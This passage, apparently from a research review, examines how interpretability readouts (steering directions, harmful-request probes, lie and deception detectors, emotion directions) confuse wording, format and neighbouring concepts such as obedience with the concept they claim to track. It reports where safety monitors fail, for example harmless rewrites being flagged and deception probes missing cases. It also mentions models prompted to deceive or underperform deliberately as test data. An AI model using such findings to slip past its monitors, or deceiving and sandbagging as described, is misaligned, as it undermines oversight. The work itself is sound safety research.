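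Part of this correlation comes from concepts where both numbers are close to zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation is about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Some correlation is also expected because both measures depend on the model's output vectors for the answer words.

Billa also trained probes on Gemma 2 2B, and their accuracy exceeded 93% at every layer from 0 to 25, although steering at early layers did nothing. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the target word's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Billa concludes that steering requires alignment with the output vocabulary, and that being able to separate the classes with a probe is not enough.

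The 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe's task was to pick out those prompts, always answering "no" would be right 98% of the time, and 88–99% of the time across the five kinds of task. Better evidence that the information was present before steering worked comes from layer 18, where the logit lens got no arithmetic answers right but a small trained network recovered 88% of them, though the network may have done some of the arithmetic itself.

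A failure to steer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a concept. For "dangerous" and "safe", the logit lens was wrong at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, and steering raised the target word's probability by only 0.001. The model may still represent danger in a form that doesn't promote the word "dangerous". Successful steering at a late layer is also weak evidence that a direction represents meaning, because a direction that only promotes words is aligned with the output vocabulary too.

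Whole sentences can be misleading for the same reason. When Billa steered from London towards Paris, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering may only have made the word "Paris" more likely, because once the model has written "Paris", it would probably mention France without further steering. An auditor can check this by inserting "Paris" into an unsteered reply and comparing the continuations.

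Steering at middle layers provides better evidence, because the rest of the network still has to process the change, but it can also promote words. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), steering at middle to late layers made the most probable next tokens more closely related to the target concept than steering at early layers did.

### Detectors that fail to steer

In their main experiment, Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real things and invented ones, as in "What is the capital of Norlandia?" A difference-in-means direction separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1. Adding this direction made the model refuse less often and make up more answers, the opposite of the expected effect. A direction built from the output vectors of cautious openings such as "Unfortunately", minus those of confident ones such as "The", reduced made-up answers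 from about 70% to about 40%.

The perfect detector may have been responding to unusual names. The length of a name's input embedding, before any layer has processed it, identified invented things with 83% accuracy. The paper points out that one attention head also separated obscure real things from famous ones, but obscure names are unusual words too. There is no particular reason to expect that adding "unusual name" to the activations would produce a refusal.

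The paper describes detection and control as nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.12 in this model and up to 0.20 in three others. Both directions in that comparison come from short word lists, and the lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both and "The" negatively in both, while "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. If all the token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the overlap alone would give a cosine of

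$$\frac{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.5}} \approx 0.11$$

The similar values across models are therefore weak evidence of how models connect detection with action. The detector built from activations doesn't have this problem, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06. Galeone and colleagues also found that such cosines don't predict whether steering will work. Even for JSON, a direction built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the one that removed the markers.

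Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions in individual attention heads that detected a concept well but suppressed it when added and promoted it when subtracted. This happened in three models and across five concepts, including short-term thinking. They could use a direction's effect on detectors in later heads to predict whether it was inverted, and reversing the inverted directions improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments. A steering effect opposite to the expected one therefore does not prove that the readout detects something else.

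The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best steers the model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the best detectors of truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. But when both disturbed unrelated text equally, the best truthfulness detector had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means.

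### Features that a probe reads and features that drive the answer

A single direction can combine parts that affect behaviour with parts that only affect the score. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for both in a truth direction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The model was told to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by their alignment with the truth direction, and then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" depended on them. The top 100 features in the two rankings shared 12 features, while fewer than one would be expected by chance.

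They then removed 16 features at a time:

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the truth direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Chosen by alignment and by how active they were | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features most aligned with the direction changed the score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. The third set had the largest effect on both the score and the answers, so much of this mismatch comes from ignoring how active each feature is. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the probe reads one set of features and the model uses another. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does influence the model's behaviour.

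Whether it does so by representing truth is less clear. In a test on 800 statements, removing features high in both rankings changed 86 of the model's 710 "True" answers to "False" (12%) and 4 of its 90 "False" answers to "True" (4%). Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features may therefore have been promoting the word "True". Asking the model to answer "A" for false statements and "B" for true ones would help show whether the features represent truth or promote that word.

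### Equal steering with different readouts

Even when steering along a direction works through the concept, this doesn't show that reading the direction measures that concept. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that geometrically different directions could have the same effect on behaviour. It concludes that behaviour alone doesn't justify claiming that a particular direction represents a concept.

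In the danger example, suppose the later layers respond to the first coordinate, danger, and ignore the second, which represents the word "warning". Adding $(1, 1.4)$ then has the same effect as adding $(1, 0)$. But when an audit uses these directions as readouts, only $(1, 0)$ ranks the cut brake lines above the coffee machine.

### A steering test with the concept's words left out

Scherbakov and colleagues measured how much steering changes vocabulary for 20 concept pairs in Qwen3-8B. For each pair, they counted the 20 words most typical of the concept's stories. These made up 1.87% of the words in unsteered answers and 2.26%, 2.83% and 3.99% at three increasing strengths. The steering scores at those strengths were 1.19, 1.33 and 1.35, so the last increase added many concept words but hardly changed the score. Across pairs, the increase in these words correlated only 0.36 with the steering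 score. Word counts therefore don't fully explain the judge's ratings, but the rated answers did contain these words, so how much they contributed is unknown.

A stricter test measures the model's decisions instead of its vocabulary. For a danger direction, the prompt might be "The kitchen smells a little odd. What should Mia do next?", and the score would be how often the model tells Mia to leave. The auditor removes words such as "danger" and "warning" from the answer before the judge reads it. The auditor should also block these words during generation, in both the steered and the unsteered runs, because once the model has written "danger", advice to leave may simply follow from that word.

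Paired questions with opposite answers help to detect a push towards "yes":

| What the direction promotes | Advice to leave, with danger words blocked | "Should Mia leave?" | "Is it fine for Mia to stay?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "danger" | little change | little change | little change |
| The word "yes" | little change | more "yes" | more "yes" |
| A judgement of danger | more often | more "yes" | more "no" |

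The auditor then repeats the test in another language and another format, using the direction built from English prose. A direction tied to particular output tokens should fail, like the function vector that promoted an opening bracket. The auditor also blocks the new language's danger words, because a direction for "danger" may promote its translations.

The auditor should also steer with a direction built from the word alone. The simplest is the output vector for "danger" minus that of a neutral word. *AutoLexSteer* builds a more careful contrast from clues. For "bank" and "treasury", both sides include clues that fit either word, such as "money", while "teller" and "bonds" each appear on only one side. With no words blocked, the auditor sets the steering strengths so that the word direction and the concept direction add the same number of danger words. The auditor then blocks those words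 and compares the advice. If both directions change the advice equally, the test has found no effect of the concept direction beyond that of the word.

Steering with random directions of the same length as the concept direction shows how much the answers change when a model is steered in any direction. The random directions should also disrupt the model on unrelated text as much as the concept direction does, because directions of the same length can differ in how disruptive they are. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a random direction matched this way raised the abstention rate by 1 to 9 percentage points on questions that models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. The direction for "unknown" raised it by 18 to 44 points.

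The auditor can connect the steering result with the readout by splitting the direction into its components and steering with each one. The direction $(1, 1.4)$ splits into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.4)$. If $(1, 0)$ produces the whole change in advice and the word component, $(0, 1.4)$, produces none, then the word component affects only the score, and the auditor should test the readout again without it.

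## How safety readouts fared under these checks

Researchers have applied some of these checks to three families of safety readout, which are meant to detect harmful requests, lies and emotions. All three had impressive early results but did worse under these checks. Some failures were caused by wording, and others by prompt format or a related concept.

### Harmful requests

Several groups had reported that probes could distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, and proposed using them as safety filters. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reproduced that result in Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts, using the last layer's activations at the last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two sets. A simple classifier that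 used only counts of words and short word sequences was 84–100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

The probes did much worse on prompts from other sources. One probe for Llama 3.1 70B was trained on harmful prompts that were mainly questions and harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset that were mainly instructions. It flagged only 0.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 5.4% of the harmless prompts in another dataset, Dolly, so a badly placed threshold can't be the whole problem. The form of the prompts is a likely cause, because AdvBench consists of harmful instructions, and a probe that had learned to detect questions would miss nearly all of them.

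To test more directly what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase these harmless rewrites. The table shows how many prompts the probes still flagged as harmful.

| Model | AdvBench rewrites | The same, paraphrased | HarmBench rewrites | The same, paraphrased |
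|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The rewriting removed the alarming words, so they can't explain most of these errors. The probes must have responded to what remained, such as sentence structure and typical phrasing. The recovery after paraphrasing is harder to interpret, because the researchers report no scores for paraphrased harmful prompts. If GPT-4o's style makes any prompt look harmless to the probe, the probe would miss paraphrased harmful prompts too.

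Many of the rewrites were also probably made from prompts in the training data. On one set of 100 harmful prompts, one of the Gemma 3 4B probes classified 11% of the rewrites correctly. A test on only a held-out fifth of the set, or 20 prompts, could not produce that figure. A rewrite of a training prompt resembles an example the probe was trained to classify as harmful, so the error rates may overstate how often the probes fail on unfamiliar prompts.

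Wording did cause errors on the safe prompts from *XSTest*, such as the one about killing a Python process, where the probes had a false positive rate of 40–80%. Format may also have caused some of these errors, since the prompts are mostly short questions. Replacing only the alarming word in each prompt would show how much that word contributed.

All these results come from the last layer. Only the AdvBench transfer test also covered the first and middle layers. Middle-layer probes flagged 32–46% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 34–43% at the last layer and 23–33% at the first, so the poor transfer isn't specific to the last layer. The comparison doesn't show whether a middle-layer probe would also flag harmless rewrites or safe prompts with alarming words.

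The first-layer probes, whose input carried little information beyond the words themselves, were still 94–98% accurate on prompts from their training sources. Surface cues were therefore enough to classify nearly all the prompts in the original test.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing, because two other classifiers, one of them a small neural network, failed in the same way. But all three learned from the same texts, in which the source of a prompt always predicted its label, so no classifier could have separated source from harm. A fairer test of probing would include the harmless rewrites among the training examples. The probes that Tsatsos trained on *XSTest* outperformed text classifiers there, which is some evidence that this could work.

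The models themselves also seem able to detect harmful prompts. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether a prompt was harmful, they answered correctly 96.5–100% of the time on four collections, including AdvBench and Dolly. This is good evidence that the poor transfer came from the probes. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also asked about the harmless rewrites, because a model could answer correctly on ordinary collections by relying on alarming words.

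### Lie detectors and what goes with truth

In September 2026, von Klinski and colleagues tested lie detectors on 1,486 factual questions. Each of three models answered every question twice, once as a normal assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. For example, the normal assistant said the 1969 Moon landing was real, while a conspiracy theorist character said the government had filmed it on a secret set. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the normal assistant consistently said, even if it fitted the character.

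Most of the nine earlier probes did well at first, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94 in Llama 3.3 70B. But the system prompt, the instruction that sets up the model's role, also predicted the label perfectly. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character prompt. They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. The reply is either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Other items demand round brackets, so the type of bracket doesn't reveal the answer.
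- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds of a game award points for false answers, which makes a false answer more probable than a true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to disagree. The reply gives either 42 or 13.

The table shows how well each probe ranked true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
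|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-plays with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
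| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| The researchers' own data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

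Most of the earlier probes scored below 0.2 on the compliance test, far below chance, so they reliably ranked the false answer that followed the rule higher. Individual tokens can't easily explain this, since both kinds of bracket appear on both sides. The failure comes from a neighbouring concept, obedience to instructions, which usually goes with truth in the training data. When a user asks for a fact, only a true statement does what the user asked. The one high score, 0.956, belongs to a probe that ranks answers the wrong way round on the original prompts.

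### How conflicting examples changed the result

The researchers trained their own probe on simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. They added examples in which the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. For instance, one prompt instructs the model to always answer "No" and asks whether oxygen has the symbol O, so the true answer, "Yes", disobeys the instruction. The training data includes both answers, each labelled by whether it is true.

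These examples made up a third of the training data. A difference in means would still have contained some obedience, because two thirds of the true answers followed the request and only one third of the false ones did. By the earlier formula, the weight of obedience in the direction would have fallen from 1 to 1/3. The researchers instead trained a logistic regression classifier, which can remove more of the obedience because truth now predicts the label in every example and obedience doesn't.

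The reading position and the prompt format also changed, so each change was tested separately. Reading at the marker that ends the assistant's turn, instead of at the statement's last token, raised the AUROC on the original prompts from 0.628 to 0.900 but left the compliance score at only 0.164. Adding the conflicting examples raised compliance to 1.000 and the score with a shared character prompt to 0.975, even without the statements about elements. The better reading position therefore made the probe more accurate overall, while the conflicting examples stopped it from tracking obedience.

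The perfect compliance and likelihood scores are unsurprising, since the new examples were designed to separate truth from both. The persona-belief test is more informative because no training example covered it. The tests with character prompts also use far more varied questions than the training data, but they control less for style. A normal assistant cites expert consensus, while a conspiracy theorist says "It's obvious", so a probe that detects the character's tone could do well even when the system prompt is the same. The researchers' probe probably did not learn to detect tone, because its training statements have no such tone, but a word-only baseline on the answers would help rule this out.

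The three confounds don't fully explain the earlier probes' failures. For the nine earlier probes in Llama, the rank correlation between the compliance score and the score with a shared character prompt was −0.18. Of the nine, the probe trained on true and false replies to the same prompt had the lowest compliance score but the highest score with a shared character prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 with a shared character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounds remain.

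Their own probe also performed poorly in some cases. In Gemma 3 27B, its AUROC fell to 0.693 for a Harry Potter character when both answers followed the same prompt. Fictional characters were the hardest in every model, perhaps because the training texts describe their worlds in so much detail that the model stores fictional facts alongside real ones.

### Probes for different kinds of deception

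Natarajan, Jain and colleagues studied probes built from honest and dishonest instructions in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). In the training data, the same true statement follows both instructions, so only the instruction differs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported an AUROC above 0.96 for such a probe on tests that included insider trading and deliberate underperformance. In Gemma 2 9B, a probe built from the same instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten data sets and only 0.374 on one of them.

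The researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, statements, layers and token positions. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and none of the other three choices accounted for more than 3%. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but changing an instruction changes both its wording and the intent it describes, so the result doesn't show which of these the probes detect. Noël's directions for evaluation awareness also depended heavily on how the prompts framed the situation.

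The researchers then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best pair for each data set after seeing the results gave an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for a single pair chosen on separate data. Some but not all of that gain comes from choosing on the test data. The probe that did best on one half of a data set also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On new data written for each kind of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with about three expected by chance.

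In one error that resembles the compliance failures, the standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive. The model had been prompted to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. A probe built from instructions about overt lies classified the answer correctly.

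### Whether a false statement in a game is a lie

Deception probes can flag false statements that aren't meant to deceive. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on such statements from Llama 3.3 70B. The probes flagged 87–100% of the replies when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line.

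The clearest evidence that the probes weren't detecting intent comes from recited lines. The researchers took deceptive replies from a role-play and asked the model to repeat them word for word as part of a rehearsal. This removed the intent to deceive, but the probes still flagged nearly all the recited replies. The probes could have been responding to the words, the falsehood or the role-play setting.

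The probes did much better on translations and paraphrases, with false positive rates below 36%. The change of language can't fully explain this, even if the probes may have relied on English words that the Spanish translations removed, because the paraphrases were in English and kept much of the same subject matter. Presenting the job as a writing or translation task, as both prompts did, may have mattered more. The model also tended to comment on its own paraphrase, and averaging over the whole reply would dilute the signal from the deceptive part.

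The results for characters with limited knowledge were mixed. The role-play probe flagged 96% of answers from a medieval peasant, while the probe trained on instructions flagged 4%. Both flagged few answers from a visiting alien, whose answers could be true. In the paper's example, the alien names Russia as the largest country.

Whether these are false positives depends on what the detector is for. By the definition in the September stress test, a false answer in "wrong answers only" is a lie because it contradicts what the normal assistant would say. Gupta and colleagues count the same answer as honest. Their definition suits an audit concerned with a model trying to mislead people, while the stress test's suits one concerned with users receiving false information for any reason. The probe's success in the stress test is therefore evidence about detecting falsehood, but not about detecting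 deceptive intent.

### Emotion directions in Claude and in an open model

Sofroniew and colleagues claimed that their 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 do more than detect emotional text. They reported that the directions are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, with one main axis running from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to aroused. They also reported that steering with the directions can induce misaligned behaviour, and they described the model as having "functional emotions". To reduce confounds, they identified the main axes along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues and removed those axes from every direction.

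*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the extraction with Gemma 2 27B, a model without assistant training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 new stories for the replication using the original prompt. Hollowell read 300 of them and found none that broke the ban on naming the emotion.

The arrangement was broadly similar. For the 45 emotions with human ratings, the main axis correlated with pleasantness at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The second axis correlated with arousal at 0.67, compared with 0.66 in Claude. But the arousal correlation appeared only in the later layers, and its median fell to 0.43 with random subsets of 27 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

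Hollowell also built directions from Gemma's averaged input embeddings, before any layer had processed the stories.

| Measure | Input embeddings | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings of pleasantness | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Vocabulary alone therefore produces much of the arrangement, which agrees with Barenholtz's results for static vectors. The similarity of "afraid" and "scared" is almost no evidence that the layers represent emotion, because it was already there before the first layer. Arousal is better evidence of processing, but it is the less stable of the two axes.

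Agreement between models has a similar limitation. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared directions for 21 emotions and found that, for five model families, the matrices of similarities between emotions had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 with one another. But all the models read the same passages, and Cui and colleagues showed that shared inputs can make two networks look alike. When Jeong instead had the models generate text and varied details of that method, such as the number of samples and the reading position, the correlation within a model fell to about 0.02 to 0.03. A replication that closely matches the original method, as Hollowell's does, therefore gives little evidence about whether the result would hold under a different method.

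### Where the emotion directions peak

Hollowell scored 25.1 million tokens of web text, conversations and other documents to see what the directions respond to outside the stories. For 90 of the 171 emotions (52.6%), the highest score fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Some of the highest-scoring passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, including one from a patent for a combustion engine.

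Numbers were the largest group. In one source, the publishers had replaced people's names with labels such as "NAME_1", and the scores for 36 emotions peaked on the digit in a label. Eight of ten directions for joyful emotions peaked on the same digit in the same conversation. Sixteen fear directions also shared most of their highest-scoring passages, which often described a racing heart. So even if the directions for "frightened" and "scared" differ slightly, an auditor can't tell from their highest scores which of the two a text expresses.

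In the random-direction control, random directions peaked on uninformative tokens 66.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion directions. Extreme scores therefore tend to fall on these tokens whatever the direction, so the 52.6% doesn't show a problem specific to emotion directions. The peaks may also contain real information about emotion, since earlier research found that models partly summarise a passage's sentiment at punctuation marks and names. Hollowell's test doesn't distinguish such a summary from an artefact, but either way an auditor can't locate an emotion by finding the highest-scoring token.

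The directions don't seem to be simple detectors for the emotion's name. Of the highest-scoring documents, 148 contained the name, and the score peaked on it in only 9 (6.1%). Hollowell concludes that the readout usually peaks on other tokens. But these documents average about 1,150 tokens, so if the name appeared once, a randomly chosen token would land on it less than 0.1% of the time. The peak therefore falls on the name far more often than chance would predict.

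Hollowell also reports that the directions behave on natural text as their arrangement predicts. For each pair of emotions, Hollowell measured how strongly the two scores rose and fell together across tokens. These correlations matched the cosines between the directions almost perfectly ($r = 0.907$). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because some agreement is built in. If activations have covariance $\Sigma$, the scores along two directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ have the correlation

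$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

If activations vary equally and independently in every coordinate, this equals the cosine between the directions, whether or not they represent emotions. Random directions with the same cosines between them would be a useful control.

The replication doesn't test the claims about behaviour, because Hollowell didn't steer the model, but it shows which words to block in a steering test. In Gemma, for example, the "nervous" direction most strongly promotes tokens that are forms of "anxiety" and "nervousness". The original study's painkiller template is still better evidence than the arrangement of emotions that the directions track meaning, because only the dose changes in the template's wording.

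### Words, format and neighbouring concepts

The failures differ between the three families, and so do the gaps in the evidence.

| Readout | Words | Format | Neighbouring concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40–80% of safe prompts with alarming words flagged, though question format may contribute | most harmless rewrites flagged until paraphrased | hardly tested |
| Lies | few direct tests | system prompt predicts the label in the first character test | obedience, likelihood and a character's beliefs mistaken for truth |
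| Emotions | input embeddings reproduce much of the arrangement | peaks on name labels, punctuation and spaces | related emotions share their peaks |

Some harmful-request probes still flagged rewrites that no longer contained the suspicious words, so removing those words from the training data would do little to fix them. The auditor would need harmless training prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones. For lie probes, the auditor needs examples in which truth and obedience conflict. Matching the vocabulary wouldn't separate the two, because "Yes" can be a true answer, an obedient one or both. For emotion probes, the auditor needs texts with similar vocabulary but different feelings, and should score whole passages instead of looking for the highest-scoring token.

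A failed readout also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. The clearest evidence comes from the lie detectors. The models consistently gave the correct facts when acting as normal assistants, and a probe trained on better data distinguished true from false answers where the earlier probes had failed. The activations therefore contained the information, and the earlier probes had learned the wrong thing. The evidence for harmful requests is slightly weaker. The models classified most prompts correctly when asked, but nobody has retrained those probes on the harmless rewrites.

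It's harder to tell for deceptive intent. In the study of different kinds of deception, probes trained and tested on the same data set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Something in the activations therefore separates honest from deceptive replies within each set, but it could be a cue specific to that set. In the tests on recited lines, two particular probes couldn't separate intent from falsehood or role-play, but the model may still be able to.

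Evaluation awareness is the concept that the model itself may lack, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did no better than chance when asked to sort the crossed prompts. Better training data might therefore not improve its readout.
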